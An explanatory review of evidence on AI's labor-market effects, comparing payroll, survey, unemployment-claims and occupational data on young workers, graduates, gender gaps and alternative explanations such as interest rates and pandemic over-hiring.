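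Over a longer period, some of the smaller occupations had much larger percentage losses. Between May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and May 2025, employment fell 26.2 percent for credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, 20.8 percent for broadcast announcers and disc jockeys, and 13.2 percent for sales engineers. These comparisons don't show how fast these occupations were shrinking before 2022, so they can't separate the effect of AI from older trends.

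Bureau of Labor Statistics staff chose the 18 occupations on the older list because they expected AI to affect employment there, though the Bureau warned that the list was not "exhaustive or definitive." The Bureau made no such judgment about employment for the new categories. A decline among the 18 is therefore some evidence that the staff chose well, but it is little evidence about the 206 occupations in the very high category.

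Since the Bureau publishes employment for detailed occupations every year, anyone could now compare the four categories in the same way. A useful comparison would also cover the years before 2022, to see whether employment in the categories was already growing at different rates.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence of a change comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company that serves roughly one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records, which are large enough to compare workers of different ages in the same occupations, to track monthly employment through September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after adjustment for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of experienced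 workers stayed stable.

In August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) reported a gap of 19 percent as of June. Measured the same way, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in about a year. The 19 percent figure can't be compared with the earlier 16 percent because the new figure does not adjust for changes at each company.

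The researchers divided occupations into five groups using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The gap compares the two changes:

gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

The gap would have been 11 percent if employment in the less exposed occupations had stayed flat, so growth in those occupations accounts for almost half of the actual gap.

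The 19 percent gap is compatible with a large shift in which occupations young people work in and a much smaller loss of employment overall, because a young person who can't get an exposed job may take a less exposed one. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, and 10 of the jobs move from the first group to the second. Employment is now 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, but just as many young people have jobs as before. The 19 percent gap therefore doesn't mean that AI has put 19 percent of young workers out of work.

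Such a shift can still lower workers' earnings. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for new graduates with the most AI-exposed college majors, and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The paper measures exposure by major, so it can include graduates who never entered the occupation they trained for, which occupation data can't do.

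In the ADP records, young workers' employment seems to have fallen mainly because companies hired fewer of them, and less because they left or lost their jobs. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which schools and manuals can teach, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. This pattern fits what LLMs are good at, since they learn from text, but it doesn't prove that they caused it.

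The revision also gives several reasons to doubt the size of the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. The discrepancy between ADP and the surveys is greatest in education, health care and public administration, and part of the discrepancy comes from recent changes to the population weights in a Census survey. Estimates that adjust for each company's overall hiring, like the 16 percent figure from 2025, still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation.

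Other data partly support the finding. Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain since 2022, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. But exposed work has not shrunk for every group of young people. Among young college graduates, management, business and financial occupations have had some of the most job growth since 2019, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

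Brynjolfsson and his coauthors find that companies have so far changed employment more than base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), two researchers at the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Claude records to measure exposure, and found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. They put the decline at 24.3 percent for service workers, but a handful of occupations could determine that result because few service occupations are likely to have high Claude use. The two studies also measure pay differently. The ADP result from Brynjolfsson and his coauthors excludes bonuses and equity, and concerns what employers pay people of different ages.

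### Unemployment in the household survey

The Current Population Survey is a monthly government survey of households that covers people with and without jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory used it to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest coverage scores and the 30 percent with zero coverage. According to Anthropic, unemployment followed similar trends in both groups after the pandemic. The gap in unemployment between them has changed slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

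Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a relative increase in unemployment of about 1 percentage point, so the absence of a clear effect rules out a large increase. If unemployment among the most exposed workers had doubled, as national unemployment did in the 2007–2009 recession, from 3 to 6 percent, they should have seen it, but a rise from 3 to 3.5 percent could have gone unnoticed.

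Unemployment is a poor measure for people entering the workforce. The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, so someone looking for a first job has no occupation and so no exposure score. Someone who gives up and returns to school isn't counted as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who started a new job each month. About 2 percent a month started one in an occupation with zero coverage, and that rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Over the period since ChatGPT's release, it averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level.

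That result is barely statistically significant, but the researchers found no such drop among workers over 25, which agrees with the payroll records. They also point out that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. Survey data can also wrongly show a job change when someone describes the same job slightly differently.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the same survey's data for June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because recent graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for its effect to be measurable. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older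 graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Those results are reassuring about recent graduates as a group, but they don't rule out a shift from exposed to less exposed jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed.

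The Budget Lab at Yale uses the survey to track the mix of occupations across the whole workforce, which should change faster than usual if AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Researchers from the Brookings think tank who worked on its October 2025 report described the labor market as mostly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes a similar result from June 2026. The change in the mix was somewhat sharper than in the months after earlier technologies arrived, but still resembled the changes seen as computers and the internet spread. The Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

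The mix of occupations is a good measure of large disruptions but not of small ones. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so even a sizable fall in their employment in some occupations would barely change the mix.

The Economic Innovation Group's analysis of the survey most strongly contradicts the idea that exposure leads to job loss. According to Brookings, it found that unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. However, the survey's sample is much smaller than ADP's, which makes it hard to compare several levels of exposure within a narrow age group.

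### Men and women in the same occupations

Pew Research Center used the same survey to compare how men's and women's employment changed between 2017–19 and the period from January 2023 to June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*). Pew made its own exposure score from O*NET tasks, which covers 480 occupations and runs from 0 to 3.5 (*Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds*, 2026). Construction laborers score 0.70, bank tellers 1.64 and software developers 3.10.

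Each additional point of exposure was associated with 6.3 percent more employment growth for men and 0.2 percent more for women. At the top of the exposure scale, the modeled growth was 17.8 percent for men, 0.5 percent for women, and 9.3 percent for both together. At the bottom, employment fell by 4.9 percent for men and 0.1 percent for women.

The difference comes mostly from workers without a bachelor's degree:

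| Education | Men, change per point of exposure | Women, change per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +0.8% | +0.7% |

The figures for workers with a bachelor's degree are not statistically significant.

Adkins (2026) points out in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that women without degrees often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, while men without degrees more often drive trucks or work in construction. This explains why exposure matters to more of these women than men, but it doesn't explain Pew's gap, because Pew compared the growth of men's and women's employment within the same occupation. If AI reduced the need for receptionists, it should affect both male and female receptionists.

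Part of the explanation may be that few men without degrees work in highly exposed occupations, so a small change in their number is a large percentage change. Suppose an office has 90 female and 10 male receptionists, and over several years men replace two of the women. Women's employment falls by about 2 percent and men's rises by 20 percent, though the total number of receptionists hasn't changed. Pew also cautions that its results don't establish that AI caused the differences. The comparison starts years before ChatGPT, so it includes the pandemic's effects on men's and women's work.

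ADP payroll records don't show the same pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that the gap between young men's and young women's job growth is roughly the same at every level of exposure in these records, which cover 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. If AI were driving that gap, it should widen as exposure rises. Pew's data cover all ages and a much longer period, so both results could be correct, but together they are weak evidence that AI affects women more than men in the same job.

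### Unemployment claims in California

California's tracker of unemployment claims measures layoffs more directly. An executive order of 21 May 2026 required the state to publish such a dashboard by 19 August, according to CAPPS's *New Developments for California Employers*. The California Policy Lab, the University of California research institute that developed the tracker, says it launched on 25 June, while the state says it launched in July.

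*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) measures exposure using claimants' last occupation, which they choose from a list when they file. The paper gives each occupation two exposure scores: the half-credit version of the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and an early measure of Claude use from February 2025. It classifies the top quarter of scores as high exposure, the bottom quarter as low, and the rest as moderate. The results did not change when the researchers used Anthropic's newer coverage score.

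The share of claims from highly exposed occupations rose only slightly after ChatGPT's release, using the 2023 ratings:

| Exposure | Share of claims, 2017–2019 | Share of claims, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Moderate | 41.0% | 39.6% |
| High | 27.8% | 30.3% |

The increase is not statistically significant, and Hyman and colleagues found no evidence of a statewide surge in AI-related layoffs through May 2026. Even a significant increase would be hard to interpret, because the tracker gives the number and share of claims, not the share of an occupation's workers who file one. If exposed occupations make up a larger share of the workforce than they did in 2018, they should also account for a larger share of claims, even if no worker's risk of a layoff has changed.

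Claims did rise clearly for some groups. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were about 16,000, still above the November 2022 level. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and were elevated in the information and professional services industries.

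The timing fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. Claims from college graduates peaked eight months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganized their work around it, and then fell while AI improved greatly. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of people filing claims began to rise several months before the release. Hyman and colleagues attribute the first increase mostly to the aftermath of the pandemic. They find the pandemic a less convincing explanation for the high claims in 2025 and 2026, but they don't confidently attribute those to AI either.

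The tracker's ability to detect AI-related layoffs was tested on six large employers that had publicly announced such layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from these companies' former workers rose sharply from around 100 a week in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people from highly exposed occupations. About 58 percent of the affected employees filed a claim within ten weeks.

The jump in claims shows that laid-off office workers do use unemployment insurance, which was uncertain because California pays at most $450 a week. It is weaker evidence that the tracker can identify AI as the cause, because claims would rise just as much if a technology company cut the same jobs to save money. The researchers also relied partly on companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI rather than to falling sales.

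Unemployment claims have not surged since the report came out. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) counted about 49,800 new claims a month from workers in highly exposed occupations in October 2026 using the 2023 ratings, down 1.3 percent from the month before. It counted 64,500 using Claude records, down 2.0 percent. These figures are seasonally adjusted three-month averages, and both declines are within the recent normal range.

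California has not committed to using the Bureau's categories in the tracker. The state's Employment Development Department welcomed them but gave no date or method for using them, and its page for the tracker, *AI and the Labor Market*, lists only the two original measures.

Switching to the Bureau's categories might make less difference than it seems, because the Bureau also uses the 2023 ratings and Claude records, and its very high category contains about a quarter of occupations, much like the tracker's top group. A single federal label would be easier to explain to the public than two scores. But the two scores disagree about which claims come from highly exposed occupations, and the state would hide that disagreement by replacing them with one category.

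### Why the findings differ

Many of these results are compatible because they concern different workers and different outcomes.

| Source | Workers | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22 to 25 | Number employed | Less exposed workers of the same age, since November 2022 |
| Anthropic | All ages, and 22 to 25 for hiring | Unemployment and new jobs | Occupations with zero coverage |
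| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates | Unemployment | Earlier summers, older graduates, young people without degrees |
| Smith | Men and women, all ages | Number employed | 2017–19 |
| Hyman and colleagues | People filing claims | New unemployment claims | 2017–19 and November 2022 |

The choice of outcome probably matters most. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 young customer service representatives leave for other jobs over a year, and the company hires only 20 replacements. Its payroll shows 10 percent fewer young workers, but nobody has lost a job, so there are no unemployment claims. The 10 people it would otherwise have hired may be working elsewhere, studying or looking for a first job, and the household survey can't be used to connect any of them with customer service. If AI mainly reduces hiring, the effect should appear first in payroll records.

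Unemployment claims are an especially poor measure of what happens to young people, because many haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate increase among younger claimants, which they say is unsurprising for this reason. Their result doesn't contradict the payroll study.

Age also matters, because a slowdown in hiring reduces the number of young employees within a few years, while the number of experienced ones can stay the same for much longer. Everyone aged 22 to 25 in 2022 had left that age group by 2026, so employers had to hire new young workers just to keep its numbers steady. A study of all ages will mostly cover people hired before ChatGPT existed.

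The starting date can also change the result. Pew's comparison with 2017–19 spans the pandemic, the hiring boom that followed and the arrival of ChatGPT. The payroll gap is measured from November 2022, which better isolates the period since ChatGPT arrived but makes the result depend on whether that month was typical.

Exposure measures are another source of disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap among young workers persists with alternative measures. In Yin and Ogut's estimates, however, the effect on workers under 25 was positive or negative depending on whose chat records they used.

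### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Economists at Google argued that rising interest rates, not AI, explained the weak employment of exposed young workers, Fortune reports. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, and companies may cut hiring first in office work that AI can also do. The timing gives this explanation some support. Iscenko and Millet found, in a study described by Brookings, that job postings declined more in exposed occupations but that the decline began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

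Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they adjust for how much rising rates affected different jobs. This is a good answer to the claim that interest rates explain the whole decline, but a weaker answer to the claim that they started it, because AI could have become the main cause later.

Other critics blame technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic and the cutbacks that followed. But the gap in the payroll data persists when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded. Exposed young workers' relative position had also returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. Over-hiring explains the California claims much better, since they rose most among college graduates, in technology-related industries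 and in the Bay Area, and peaked in 2023.

Remote work is a possible cause because many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home, where it is harder to train a beginner. The payroll gap also persists after adjusting for remote work. But when Fairlie and Wu tested whether graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to AI exposure or to remote work, they found some evidence of a link with remote work. AI exposure and remote work overlap so much that a modest sample can't reliably separate their effects.

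Torsten Slok, who co-wrote the Apollo study, argues that young people are struggling because employers are hiring and firing few people. A general slowdown would reduce young people's chances in all occupations, but their employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. For Slok's explanation to be right, hiring must have slowed more in exposed occupations for some reason other than AI.

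Education is probably the most serious problem for the payroll result, because the gap shrinks when the researchers account for it. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that weakened the market for graduates would look like an effect of AI exposure. But if AI does much of the work that companies used to give new graduates, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted figure is clearly right.

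Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also argue that none of the rival explanations naturally predicts the whole pattern, in which young workers lose ground mainly where AI automates tasks. The concentration among the young is weak evidence by itself, because any slowdown in hiring affects beginners first. The link with automation is stronger evidence, although companies were already automating some of the same work, such as data entry, before LLMs arrived. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* describes the patterns as "early, descriptive indicators" rather than estimates of what AI caused.

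Better evidence would have to show which companies adopted AI and when. If the same occupation shrank at companies that adopted AI and grew at similar companies that did not, interest rates and an oversupply of graduates would be much less plausible explanations. Hyman and colleagues say they can't attribute California's claims to AI without such information. They also cite a study of Danish administrative records by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that companies adopting AI did not significantly change their employment patterns.
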